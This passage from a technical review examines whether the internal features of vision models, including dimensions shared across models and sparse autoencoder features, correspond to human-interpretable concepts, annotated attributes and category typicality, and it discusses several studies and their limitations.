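For example, a raw agreement of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost zero and 0.54. Repeated factorizations of the same model had a median agreement of 0.84, so the most "universal" dimension reached only 64% of that practical ceiling. The one-to-one rule also lowers the score when models divide the same content differently. If one model has a single dimension for animals and another has separate ones for mammals and birds, at most one of those two can count as its match.

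### What people see in the shared dimensions

Online participants rated 1,059 dimensions that represented the full set. They saw the 64 photographs with the highest values on each dimension, with no object appearing twice, and labeled the dimension "semantic", "visual", "both" or "neither". The majority answer was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions. Among the most universal, it was "neither" for only 4% and "semantic" or "both" for 80%. The proportion of purely visual dimensions was about the same at all levels of universality.

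People usually recognize something in the dimensions that models share, and it usually concerns what the objects are. But individual ratings are noisy. A typical rater agreed with the majority about two-thirds of the time, and when the researchers split the raters into random halves, the halves typically chose the same label in 57% of splits. The ratings are also based only on each dimension's top images, which made an "animal" dimension in VGG-16 look purer than it was.

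Two further measures don't rely on raters. The first is category consistency, the share of a dimension's variance that lies between objects rather than among the 12 photographs of each object. A "car" dimension scores high because its values are similar for all 12 photographs of cars, while a "red" dimension scores lower because its values differ between red cars and blue ones. The correlation between category consistency and universality was 0.63. About 78% of the variance was between objects in the most universal tenth of dimensions, compared with about 29% in the least universal tenth.

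For the second measure, the researchers tried to predict each dimension from the objects' names, represented as vectors from the language model BERT, and separately from simple image statistics such as color and contrast. The more universal a dimension was, the better the names predicted it (a correlation of 0.62), but universality was unrelated to how well the image statistics predicted it. The overall pattern is therefore unlikely to come from labelers projecting meaning onto the dimensions, although any single label could still be wrong.

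The choice of layer might have favored object concepts, since many of these models classify images right after that layer. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis at three earlier depths. At each depth, raters found the more universal dimensions easier to interpret. But near the input, raters called only 3% of dimensions semantic and 14% mixed, so models share object concepts mainly in their later layers.

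### Learning, design or the photographs?

The researchers conclude that no single design choice explains universality. There is fairly good evidence that architecture, size and accuracy do not explain it. Among 64 models with the same ImageNet training, architecture type made no significant difference, and a model's average universality was unrelated to its number of parameters or its ImageNet accuracy.

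The evidence about training is weaker. A comparison of self-supervised methods used ten models, and a comparison of training with and without captions used nine, too few to rule out a substantial effect. Training clearly mattered in a family of networks that shared an architecture and a set of images but learned different tasks. The networks trained to classify objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, and one trained to remove noise from images had the least universal. In another family, a network trained only on faces had an average universality of 0.056, compared with 0.106 for its counterpart trained on ImageNet. Models may therefore converge partly because researchers give them similar tasks and images.

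To measure how much agreement arises without learning, the researchers gave 79 architectures random weights and compared them with the trained models. The untrained networks' dimensions averaged 0.047, barely above the 0.030 for random noise and far below the 0.196 for trained models. But when the untrained networks were compared with one another, they averaged 0.223. That agreement can only come from the photographs and the architectures, so recurrence alone is not evidence that a model has learned anything. The dimensions that trained models share appear to be learned, because untrained networks largely lack them.

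### Agreement with people and monkeys

If the shared dimensions resemble human ones, they should predict human choices better than the rest do. The researchers split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a more model-specific half, then used each half to predict people's choices in the triplet task. The universal halves were right 42% of the time and the model-specific halves 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The difference is consistent but small. The best possible score, or noise ceiling, is about 68.7%, so the universal halves cover only about a quarter of the distance between guessing and that ceiling.

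Models with higher average universality tended to predict human choices more accurately (correlation 0.76). Universality among untrained networks also correlated with their accuracy (0.67), though they predicted choices only slightly better than chance. Part of the link with human behavior may therefore come from the photographs and the architectures.

The macaque result is harder to explain in that way. It uses recordings from two monkeys that viewed the same photographs, taken in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognizing objects. Models with more universal dimensions predicted this activity better (a correlation of 0.74), and the universal halves again did better than the model-specific ones. Among untrained networks, the correlation was only 0.06. Adjusting for category consistency barely changed the correlation for trained models (0.76) but lowered the correlation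 with human choices to 0.58. Monkeys also don't know the English names of the objects, so a shared vocabulary can't explain why the dimensions fit their brain activity.

### The illegible dimensions matter as much

To test whether the model-specific dimensions matter, the researchers removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the other 49 reproduced the model's table of similarities. The size of this loss was unrelated to universality, with a correlation of 0.01 across all dimensions and a median correlation of 0.08 within models. On average, the dimensions that people can't interpret matter as much as the interpretable ones in determining which photographs a model treats as alike. Someone who examines only the interpretable dimensions will therefore miss a large part of how the model organizes images.

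This test covers only the similarities, so a dimension could account for many of them and still have little effect on which label a classifier chooses.

Some illegible dimensions may also be mixtures of legible features. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* notes that its method can't recover features in superposition. SAEs are meant to separate such features, but it is less certain that they find the same features each time they are trained.

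### A different dictionary from each training run

SAE training usually starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs four times on the same encoder and images, changing only the seed. They paired the features of different runs one to one and averaged the cosine similarity of the paired directions. For DINOv2 and a dictionary of 2,000 features, the average was 0.54 with TopK and 0.71 with an L1 penalty. Random directions would give about 0.1, so the runs were similar but far from identical. For example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another, with a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

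An average of 0.54 could mean that about half the features reappear and the rest are new, or that nearly all reappear in altered form. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined individual features in the language model GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never, and the first group was larger.

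The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of GPT-2's vectors, and removing them harmed its predictions far more than removing unstable ones. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that universal dimensions are no more important than others, because the two studies measured different kinds of recurrence. A feature could appear in every dictionary for DINOv2, and be very important to that model, without existing in CLIP.

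The individual directions of the unstable features changed between runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace each time, so they were not just noise. Suppose animal photographs vary in fur length and darkness. One run might find a direction for each property, while another finds one direction for long, dark fur and another for short, dark fur. Both pairs cover the same two-dimensional space, and a label such as "long fur" describes only one way of dividing it. A feature's failure to reappear is therefore weak evidence that the encoder lacks the information. It is better evidence that the label doesn't name a natural unit of the model, at least if vision encoders behave like GPT-2 in this respect.

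### Can researchers make the dictionaries agree?

Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, which restrict where the directions can point. Each direction must be a weighted average of vectors that represent real data, with no negative weights:

$$D = WC .$$

Here the rows of *D* are the dictionary's directions, *C* contains 32,000 cluster centers computed from the encoder's vectors, and each row of *W* holds weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version lets the directions differ slightly from these weighted averages of the centers. On DINOv2, it raised stability from 0.54 to 0.93 and reconstructed the vectors almost as well as an ordinary TopK SAE.

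In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue that the improvement comes from the starting point. The archetypal method starts each direction at a cluster center, and the centers are the same in every run. The dictionaries are therefore identical before training, whereas ordinary SAEs start from different random directions. To isolate the effect of the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung started an ordinary SAE from the same cluster centers. They used DINOv2 vectors from photographs of rabbits and measured the distance between runs as 1 minus the average cosine similarity of the paired features.

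| SAE | Distance between runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 |
| Ordinary TopK, started at the cluster centers | 0.068 |

The ordinary SAE with a fixed start was more stable than the archetypal one. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs from different random starts on a small language model. By a similar measure, the distance between these runs fell from 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while the distance for ordinary SAEs reached 0.17.

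These experiments cover one class of images, one layer of one language model and one set of training settings, so the archetypal constraint might help under other conditions. But the objection to the original comparison is sound. Any method gives reproducible results if every run starts from the same place, so agreement between runs is evidence that the features are really in the encoder only if the runs start from different places and then converge.

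The constraint may have a different benefit, which is to make individual features better indicators of known objects. Fel and colleagues made collages of four known objects and measured how accurately the best feature for each object indicated its presence. With DINOv2, the accuracy was 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% for TopK. Brzozowski and Chung did not repeat this test, and they leave open whether the method has advantages other than stability.

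Other remedies change the SAE itself. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows theoretically why different runs are likely to produce different dictionaries, and modifies the TopK design to reduce the problem. *Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, ties the direction that detects each feature to the direction that reconstructs it, which makes independently started runs agree more closely.

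Thasarathan and colleagues introduced universal SAEs in 2025 to compare features across models. A universal SAE learns one dictionary from several encoders at once, so each feature has a counterpart in every encoder and researchers don't have to match thousands of features afterwards. But joint training encourages shared features, so finding them is weaker evidence of convergence than finding the same features in separately trained dictionaries.

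### Do models converge at all?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that models become more alike as they grow, even when one processes images and another text. In 2026, Gröger and colleagues objected that greater width and depth inflate the usual similarity measures, and that models mainly share local neighborhoods, meaning which items are close to each other.

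The universality results are compatible with this objection. The scores don't rise with model size, as they might if size were inflating them, and the similarity tables mostly reflect close neighbors. The results support the claim that many models group the same photographs together, but they are much weaker evidence that models agree on how the groups relate to one another, such as whether tools are closer to furniture or to vehicles.

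Superposition can cause the opposite error and make models look less alike than they are. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) analyzed two models that contain the same *n* features but pack them into *m* dimensions in unrelated ways. If *m* is much smaller than *n*, the correlation between the models' similarity tables is only about *m*/*n*. With 10,000 features in 768 dimensions, the correlation would be roughly 0.08, even though the models share every feature. In simulations, pairs of models that shared only some features could score higher than more compressed pairs that shared them all.

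Real models probably don't pack their features in completely unrelated ways, but two experiments suggest that the effect exists. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained identical networks on ImageNet from different seeds. The networks' deep layers matched more closely when compared by SAE features instead of neurons. Liu and colleagues found a similar increase in most of their comparisons of vision encoders, including DINO and CLIP. Their result is less convincing because they trained the SAEs jointly, requiring each model's features to reconstruct the other model's vectors as well as its own.

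Because one error raises measured similarity and the other lowers it, how much the models converge overall remains uncertain. A low universality score could mean that other models lack a dimension, or that they contain the same features in a different arrangement. The contrast between legible and illegible dimensions is more reliable, because both kinds went through the same procedure.

### What nameable objects leave out

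THINGS consists of nameable objects, so it favors dimensions that group objects by kind, which is the type that turned out to be universal. It includes 1,854 kinds of object but shows very little of room layouts or people's actions. The researchers repeated the analysis on ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles. The ranking of models by average universality stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.81, but ObjectNet also consists of everyday objects.

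The results also leave open whether models share fine distinctions, such as the features that separate one beagle from another. When the researchers looked for shared dimensions among the 12 photographs of a single object, the scores were almost the same as chance, which they attribute to having too few photographs. The 162 models are also not a neutral sample, since people built most of them for tasks they find useful. Microscope slides or satellite images would be a harder test. Models might still share dimensions there, but most people could not readily name them.

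## Do features correspond to the attributes and objects that people annotate?

Similarity judgments show which objects people group together, but not whether a particular feature fires on striped bellies. Comparing the feature with human annotations tests this more directly. Because the comparison covers a whole collection of images, it can expose errors that don't show up in the feature's top images, such as the cages in VGG-16's "animal" dimension. But it works only for things that people have annotated.

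### Network Dissection

Researchers were comparing features with human annotations before sparse autoencoders. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) did this for single neurons in convolutional networks in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They merged several annotated collections into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts ranging from colors and textures to objects and scenes. For objects and their parts, the annotations are masks showing which pixels belong to the concept.

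For each neuron, the researchers found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations. The places above that level are its active region, *M*. They compared this region with the mask *L* of every concept, adding up the areas over all the images:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|} .$$

This score is called intersection over union (IoU). If a neuron's active region covers 300 pixels, the dogs cover 1,000 and the two share 200, the IoU is 200 / (300 + 1,000 − 200), or 0.18. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest IoU, as long as the score is above 0.04.

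This cutoff is low partly because the active region is small. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, an IoU of 0.04 means about 42% of the neuron's active region lies on the concept, but the region covers only 4% of the concept. That is much better than the IoU of about 0.005 expected by chance, but the neuron is still far from a reliable detector.

The names also come from a fixed list. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron will score badly if it responds to a recognizable concept that Broden lacks. In one network, the method named a neuron "chequered", but human raters saw windows.

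The name given to a neuron can also depend on the images used to choose it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, named the same 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, using two of the image collections in Broden. Sixty neurons got very different names, including one that was "pool-table" according to the first collection and "horse" according to the second. The name from one collection usually scored below 0.04 in the other, so polysemantic neurons that respond to both concepts are unlikely to explain most of these differences.

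### Matching several features to one attribute

Klotz and colleagues applied this kind of test to SAE features. They used bird photographs from CUB, which has 312 annotated attributes such as bill shape and belly pattern, and everyday scenes from COCO, in which people marked 80 kinds of object. The SAEs work on the class token, so each image has one vector, and a feature either fires on the image or doesn't.

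Suppose annotators marked a striped belly in photographs 1 to 5 of a set of ten bird photographs. Feature A fires only on 1, 2 and 3, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75. Feature B fires on 4 and 5, but also on 6, which annotators did not mark, so its F1 is 0.50. The simplest method matches the attribute to the single feature with the highest F1, which is A. But if a photograph counts as striped whenever A or B fires, the pair detects all five striped bellies with one false positive, and F1 rises to 0.91.

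Klotz and colleagues search for such combinations with a procedure called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP):

1. Pick the feature that best fits the marked photographs.
2. Set aside the marked photographs on which it fires.
3. Pick the feature that best fits the marked photographs that are left.
4. Keep the new feature if it raises the F1 of the whole combination, and repeat. Otherwise stop.

In the example, A misses photographs 4 and 5, which B fits well. Setting aside the photographs A already covers prevents the procedure from picking a second feature for the same ones. Suppose a feature C fires on 1, 2, 3 and 7. Its F1 of 0.67 is higher than B's, but adding it to A contributes a false alarm and no new striped bellies, so the combined F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.67. The difference can be large in practice. For one SAE trained on COCO, combining the ten features with the best individual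 scores gave 0.08, while FBMP gave 0.34, both relative to an untrained SAE.

Klotz and colleagues got the best results when they picked features by a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 0.5,$$

where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. To see why this helps, suppose a feature D fires on all five striped bellies and on three other photographs. Its F1 is slightly higher than A's (0.77 against 0.75), but its *F*<sub>0.5</sub> is much lower (0.68 against 0.88). A search that starts with D stops at 0.77, because no marked photographs are left to explain. A search that starts with A reaches 0.91. Later features can find the photographs that earlier ones missed, but they can't remove a false alarm.

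Most of the results use three or fewer features per attribute. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per bird attribute, half of the attributes needed five or fewer. A few needed more than ten, which the researchers take as a sign that the SAE hasn't properly learned those attributes.

The procedure is simpler because it ignores how strongly a feature fires. As a result, a feature that fires strongly on stripes and very faintly on many other things would get a low precision, although a person who looked at its strengths might find it quite clear. Klotz and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a feature shouldn't need different strengths to stand for different things. They also tried a matching method that uses the strengths, but the features it chose responded less well to edited images.

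### Feature splitting and absorption

A's partial coverage of the attribute has more than one possible explanation. One is feature splitting, in which a concept divides into narrower features, such as one for broad stripes and one for fine stripes. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a language model had one feature that fires on text beginning with a lowercase "l" and another that fires on text beginning with a capital "L". They don't consider this necessarily a fault, because both features are easy to identify and the finer distinction may be useful.

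Feature absorption is more misleading. Suppose A looks like a general "striped belly" feature but does not fire on photographs 4 and 5, for no apparent reason. Both show a species whose members always have striped bellies, and B, the feature for that species, represents the striped belly in place of A. Photograph 6 shows the same species from behind, so B fires there even though the annotators saw no belly to mark.

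The sparsity penalty makes this more likely. Suppose the vector for such a bird is the sum of a "striped belly" direction and a species direction, which are perpendicular and each have length 1. If A and B each supply one direction, the reconstruction is perfect and the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If B's direction instead points along the sum, B can reconstruct the vector perfectly on its own with a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. Training therefore favors the version in which A does not activate.

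Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption on artificial data with four known features. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one appeared only alongside another, the SAE's version of the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. They then found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. In one, a feature for words that start with "s" had an F1 of 0.81 but didn't fire on "short", because a feature for that word fired instead.

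Many human categories form hierarchies of this kind, such as beagles within dogs, so the same problem should affect vision encoders. An SAE could have an otherwise accurate "dog" feature that never fires on beagles.

We can't tell from a rise in F1 which of the two has happened. *Tree SAE* (2026) follows Chanin and colleagues in counting a feature as split when adding another raises F1 by more than 0.03. Adding B to A raises F1 by 0.16, whether B stands for fine stripes or for a species. Examining B's direction is more informative. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from the direction of the "short" feature, that feature no longer significantly affected the model's answer about the word's first letter.

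### Gaps inside a single object

A single object in an image can also be split among several features. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on DINOv2's patch vectors from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which every pixel has a label. A feature for staircases might fire on only some patches of a staircase, while other features fire on the rest.

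They compared the best feature for each class with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the labels to find the direction that best predicts the class. With a TopK SAE, the best feature reached only 57.5% of the probe's F1, so no single feature isolated the class information that the probe found in DINOv2's vectors.

Allowing more features to fire improved the SAE's reconstruction but made its features match objects less well. When the researchers raised the limit from 8 features per patch to 256, the share of variance that the SAE reconstructed rose from 61% to 91%, but the F1 of the best features fell from 58% of the probe's to 48%.

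Mencattini and colleagues trace the holes to the training objective, which treats each patch separately. Shuffling the patches of an image would leave the loss unchanged, so training does not favor a feature that covers a whole staircase over one that covers scattered pieces. Their alternative estimates part of each patch's description from its neighbors. It raises the figure from 57.5% to 65.4%, but reduces the reconstructed variance from 70% to 52%. Some of the gain may come from smoothing alone, because annotated objects are mostly continuous regions, so filling in holes will improve the overlap with them. It is less clear that the smoother features describe the encoder better.

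The design of the SAE and the choice of encoder both strongly affect how many annotated classes the features match. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) ranked ADE20K patches by how strongly each feature fired and calculated the average precision, which is high when the patches that show a class come first. They counted a class as found if at least one feature reached 0.3. With DINOv3, a basic SAE found 26% of the classes. A version that combines TopK with the Matryoshka design, in which the first features must be able to reconstruct the vector without the later ones, found 58%. The same design found 9% with Perception Encoder.

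### Changing one thing in the picture

All these scores are correlations, and a feature can correlate with an attribute without responding to it. Klotz and colleagues found a feature whose best match among COCO's objects was "sports ball". Its four top images were all related to tennis, but one contained no visible ball. Another match, for orange upperparts in birds, involved orange plumage in general, since the orange was on the underside in three of the four top images.

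Klotz and colleagues therefore tested the matches on two sets of edited images, which they made with FLUX.2, an image generator:

- **synCUB** has 2,933 pairs of bird pictures. The generator received a photograph to edit and a second one showing the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast, with instructions to leave everything else alone.
- **synCOCO** has 2,534 pairs of scenes. The generator removed every instance of one kind of object, such as all the umbrellas. The researchers didn't add objects, because a car doesn't plausibly fit into most scenes.

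A classifier checked each edit and flagged doubtful ones for people to review. It wasn't very reliable: when people reviewed all the scenes it had passed, they rejected 36% of them, mostly because part of the object remained. For the birds, people reviewed only the flagged pairs and a sample of the rest, and they rejected about one in ten of that sample. Some of the bird pairs therefore differ in more than the intended attribute, or don't differ in it.

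The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched features react correctly. An edit that turns a solid belly into a striped one adds one attribute and removes another. For each of the two attributes, the researchers check whether any of its matched features fires before the edit and whether any fires after it. The change is 1 if the attribute's features switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 if nothing happens. Averaging over all pairs gives Δ<sub>add</sub> for the added attributes and Δ<sub>rem</sub> for the removed ones, and

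$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

For example, suppose that in 100 such pairs the "striped" features fire on 20 pictures before the edit and 70 after, while the "solid" features fire on 80 before and 50 after. Then Δ<sub>add</sub> is 0.5, Δ<sub>rem</sub> is −0.3 and the score is 0.8. The highest possible score is 2 for the birds but 1 for the scenes, where nothing is added, so scores on the two sets aren't comparable.

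An edit might also disturb unrelated features. Klotz and colleagues checked the features matched to attributes that the edit was supposed to leave unchanged. These features changed state in 12% of cases for the scenes and 21% for the birds. The researchers describe these rates as low, but 21% is high for an edit that should affect only one part of a bird. The changes probably don't inflate the TAPAScore much, since random switches on and off cancel out in the average, but they make a single edited picture weak evidence about a single feature.

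### Larger dictionaries match better but can respond worse

Klotz and colleagues trained four types of SAE on CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. Besides TopK and Matryoshka, they used BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a batch of images rather than within each image, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each feature. The table shows how the results for birds changed with dictionary size when up to three features could be combined. The match scores are again relative to an untrained SAE.

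| SAE type | CLIP: match with annotations | CLIP: response to edits | DINOv2: match with annotations | DINOv2: response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Peaks at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Peaks at 2,048 | Peaks at 256–512, then falls |
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows the match | Peaks at 512 | Fairly stable |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the match | Peaks at 256 | Best at the largest sizes |
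| JumpReLU | Rises up to 4,096 | Fairly stable | Rises up to 4,096 | Peaks at 256–512, then falls somewhat |

TopK on CLIP is the clearest example of a misleading match score. As the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, the features that FBMP selected matched the annotations better but responded less to changes in the attributes themselves. Choosing by match score alone would have selected one of the worst dictionaries for the purpose.

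The scenes show a similar split. With CLIP, the match improved as the SAE grew, for every type of SAE, and leveled off at around 512 to 1,024 features. Beyond that, the response to edits declined for TopK and BatchTopK, and for JumpReLU at 4,096 features. Matryoshka kept improving up to 2,048 features but had lower scores overall. With DINOv2, the decline was mild.

Across all the CLIP dictionaries, those that matched the bird annotations better also tended to respond better to edits. For the scenes, the correlation was close to zero for combined features and negative for single ones, so agreement with annotations did not indicate which of these dictionaries contained features that track the objects.

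Klotz and colleagues don't establish why larger dictionaries respond worse to edits. Larger dictionaries may have room for features that track a species or a typical setting. A species feature can match "striped belly" very well because the species has stripes there, but it would probably stay active when only the belly changes. Overfitting may also contribute. CUB is a small dataset, and the larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries became worse at reconstructing new images from it. But overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because reconstruction kept improving on COCO while the response to edits fell.

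These results support using a moderate dictionary size, meaning a few hundred to about two thousand features. Many vision SAEs are much larger and are trained on far more images, so the best size for them could be quite different.

On the bird attributes, every SAE also scored well below a linear probe. Individual features did especially badly with DINOv2, and combining features helped more there than with CLIP. This difference might be due to CLIP's training on captions, which sometimes mention such attributes, but the CLIP model was also larger.

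The probe shows that the encoder's vectors contain information that predicts the annotations, but not that the encoder has the concept, because a probe can also rely on correlated cues such as reeds or species. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained concept directions for the same 32 concepts on two image collections. Each direction predicted its concept well in its own collection, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for a concept was below 0.1, meaning they were almost perpendicular. If "dog" has a different direction in each collection, neither is a reliable standard for judging a "dog" feature.

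### Annotations are a human vocabulary

A more basic objection is that all these tests compare features with a list of words that people chose in advance. A feature can score low because it is meaningless, but also because the list has no word for it or divides things differently. For example, CUB records color separately for each part of the bird, so the orange plumage feature, which detects orange anywhere on the bird, has low precision for each orange attribute, even though "orange bird" is an ordinary concept. Annotation mistakes also lower scores. One of the top images for "striped breast" clearly showed stripes that the annotators hadn't marked.

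A high score can overstate how well features correspond to an attribute, because a large enough combination of features can match almost anything. Suppose only five photographs show striped bellies, and five features each fire on a different one of them and on no other photograph, for reasons unrelated to stripes. Together they match the attribute perfectly, with an F1 of 1. Limiting combinations to three features and subtracting the score of an untrained SAE both reduce this risk. The edited images provide a further check, because an accidental combination's activations shouldn't change when the stripes are removed.

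Combining features is still legitimate when an encoder builds a human concept from several parts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi–Henry, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which learn their directions from human labels. In both, the non-negative combinations of the directions form a cone in the vector space, so we can test whether a human concept lies inside the SAE's cone even if it doesn't match any single feature. But if it takes three features to represent "striped belly", the label applies only to the combination, and it would be wrong to give it to one of the three.

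Low scores are harder to interpret, because an edit can only test an attribute that someone has already named. Beattie and colleagues instead started with the features. Without using any wing annotations, they ranked SAE features by how well each one separated two subspecies of *Heliconius* butterfly that have evolved to look almost identical. A co-author who is a butterfly expert then examined the top five features for each of three such pairs. Between 60% and 100% of them corresponded to traits that biologists already use to tell the butterflies apart, such as the shape of the rays on the hindwing. A general list of objects and parts doesn't include such traits, so a feature that tracks one would have looked like a failure. The other features in the top five may reflect quirks of these photographs or differences that nobody has described yet.

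## Do features follow typicality and the basic level, as human categories do?

Annotations record only whether a photograph shows a bird, but human categories have more structure. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, a difference psychologists call typicality. They also prefer basic-level names, such as "dog" for a beagle. A feature could fire on exactly the photographs labeled as birds without reflecting either pattern.

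### How psychologists collect category norms

Category norms are collections of such judgments, averaged over many people. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch produced the best-known ones in the 1970s. In her 1975 study, 209 English speakers rated how good an example of its category each item was, from 1 (most typical) to 7 (least typical). An orange, for example, is a typical fruit, and a squash is much less typical. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) reports that the study covered 565 items in ten categories.

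Typicality can also be measured by asking people to list members of a category. Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, used data from 250 participants who had 30 seconds per category to list as many members as they could. An item's typicality is the share of participants who listed it. This measure probably depends partly on how easily a word comes to mind, so it may favor familiar animals over good examples of the category.

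The typicality norms for the THINGS objects come from *THINGSplus* (Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart, 2023). Participants saw a category name with the names of eight members, which they dragged into order of typicality. The instructions defined the more typical member as the one more people would name first on a game show. Participants could set aside words they didn't know, so that unfamiliar objects wouldn't automatically count as atypical. The norms cover 1,448 objects in 53 categories. Random halves of the data agreed almost perfectly (0.97), and correlations with three older sets of norms ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. Because participants ordered words, the scores describe kinds of object rather than particular photographs.

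Norms can differ even on which objects belong to a category. Of the 31 objects that appear in both THINGS and Rosch's furniture list, Stoinski and colleagues count only 15 as furniture, leaving out objects such as the clock, the refrigerator and the ashtray.

Property norms record what people believe about a concept. Participants list its characteristic properties, such as "has feathers", and researchers combine the lists into a table of concepts and their properties. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025) traces this method to Rosch too, and uses language models for much of the laborious processing. Researchers could use such a table to check whether a "feathers" feature fires on the objects that people say have feathers.

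Researchers find the names people prefer for objects by showing them pictures and asking what they see. Rosch and colleagues described the basic level in 1976, and the usual explanation is that basic categories carry a lot of information and are still easy to tell apart. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) adds that people use more specific names when the detail matters. In THINGSplus, at least 20 people named the main object in each THINGS photograph. THINGS had already excluded "robin" because people consistently called it "bird", so the database lacks the textbook example of a typical bird.

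### Testing a feature against the norms

Suppose a labeler has named a feature "bird". The feature fires on photographs of all five kinds of bird below and on nothing else. Each activation strength is an average over many photographs of that kind of bird, and all the numbers are invented.

| Bird | Human typicality | Human rank | Feature strength | Feature rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.85 | 1 | 1.2 | 4 |
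| Sparrow | 0.80 | 2 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Owl | 0.60 | 3 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Chicken | 0.40 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Penguin | 0.20 | 5 | 2.4 | 1 |

Precision and recall are both 1, so the feature matches the category's extension, the set of things to which the word applies. To compare the two rankings, researchers use the Spearman correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items. The squared differences are 9, 9, 1, 1 and 16, which add up to 36, so ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. The feature ranks birds almost in reverse order of typicality, and a yes-or-no test would never reveal it.

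There is some theoretical reason to expect a positive correlation between typicality and feature strength. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) defines an item's typicality as its position along the axis that a trained network uses for a category, and a feature's strength is also a position along a direction. But the item furthest along a direction may be extreme rather than central. If the "bird" direction mainly separates birds from mammals, a flamingo could score higher than a robin.

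The reversed ranking could also come from how the birds are photographed. Penguins often fill the frame against plain snow, while robins are small and half hidden by twigs, so the feature may fire more strongly on birds that are large and clearly visible in the picture. Averaging over many photographs evens out the quirks of individual pictures, but it doesn't remove differences that affect nearly every picture of a species.

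Checking a feature's level takes a different calculation, which compares its F1 scores for categories at each level. Suppose a collection contains 100 animals, of which 40 are dogs and 5 of those are beagles. A feature fires on 38 dogs, including all the beagles, and on two wolves. Its F1 is 0.57 for "animal", 0.95 for "dog" and 0.22 for "beagle", so it fits the basic level best. One such feature is weak evidence of a humanlike preference, since a dictionary with thousands of features may have some at every level. The evidence would be stronger if, across many categories, features fit the basic level better than the levels above and below it.

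### Typicality in whole encoders

Vemuri and colleagues tested the vectors of whole models on 27 categories. They collected at least 20 web images of each item and replaced most of the backgrounds with plain white. They averaged each item's image vectors, then averaged the results across items to get a category prototype. An item's typicality for the model is its cosine similarity to the prototype. For language models, the researchers did the same with the items' names.

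| Model and input | Mean correlation with human typicality |
|---|---|
| Inception v3, images (lowest vision-only model) | 0.015 |
| ViT-Huge, images (highest vision-only model) | 0.146 |
| CLIP, images | 0.265 |
| CLIP, names | 0.412 |
| MiniLM, names (highest language model) | 0.429 |

Vision-only encoders barely reflect typicality by this measure, and CLIP's image vectors do somewhat better. The advantage of names may come partly from the human data, because people writing words under time pressure tend to produce common ones, and language models contain information about how people use words.

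Single photographs are a poor basis for this test. In a pilot with birds and the VGG-19 network, the correlation was 0.242 with averaged images. With one randomly chosen image per species, it ranged from −0.247 to 0.469 over 100 trials. A researcher who tested a "bird" feature on one photograph of each species could therefore find a positive or negative correlation, depending on which photographs were used.

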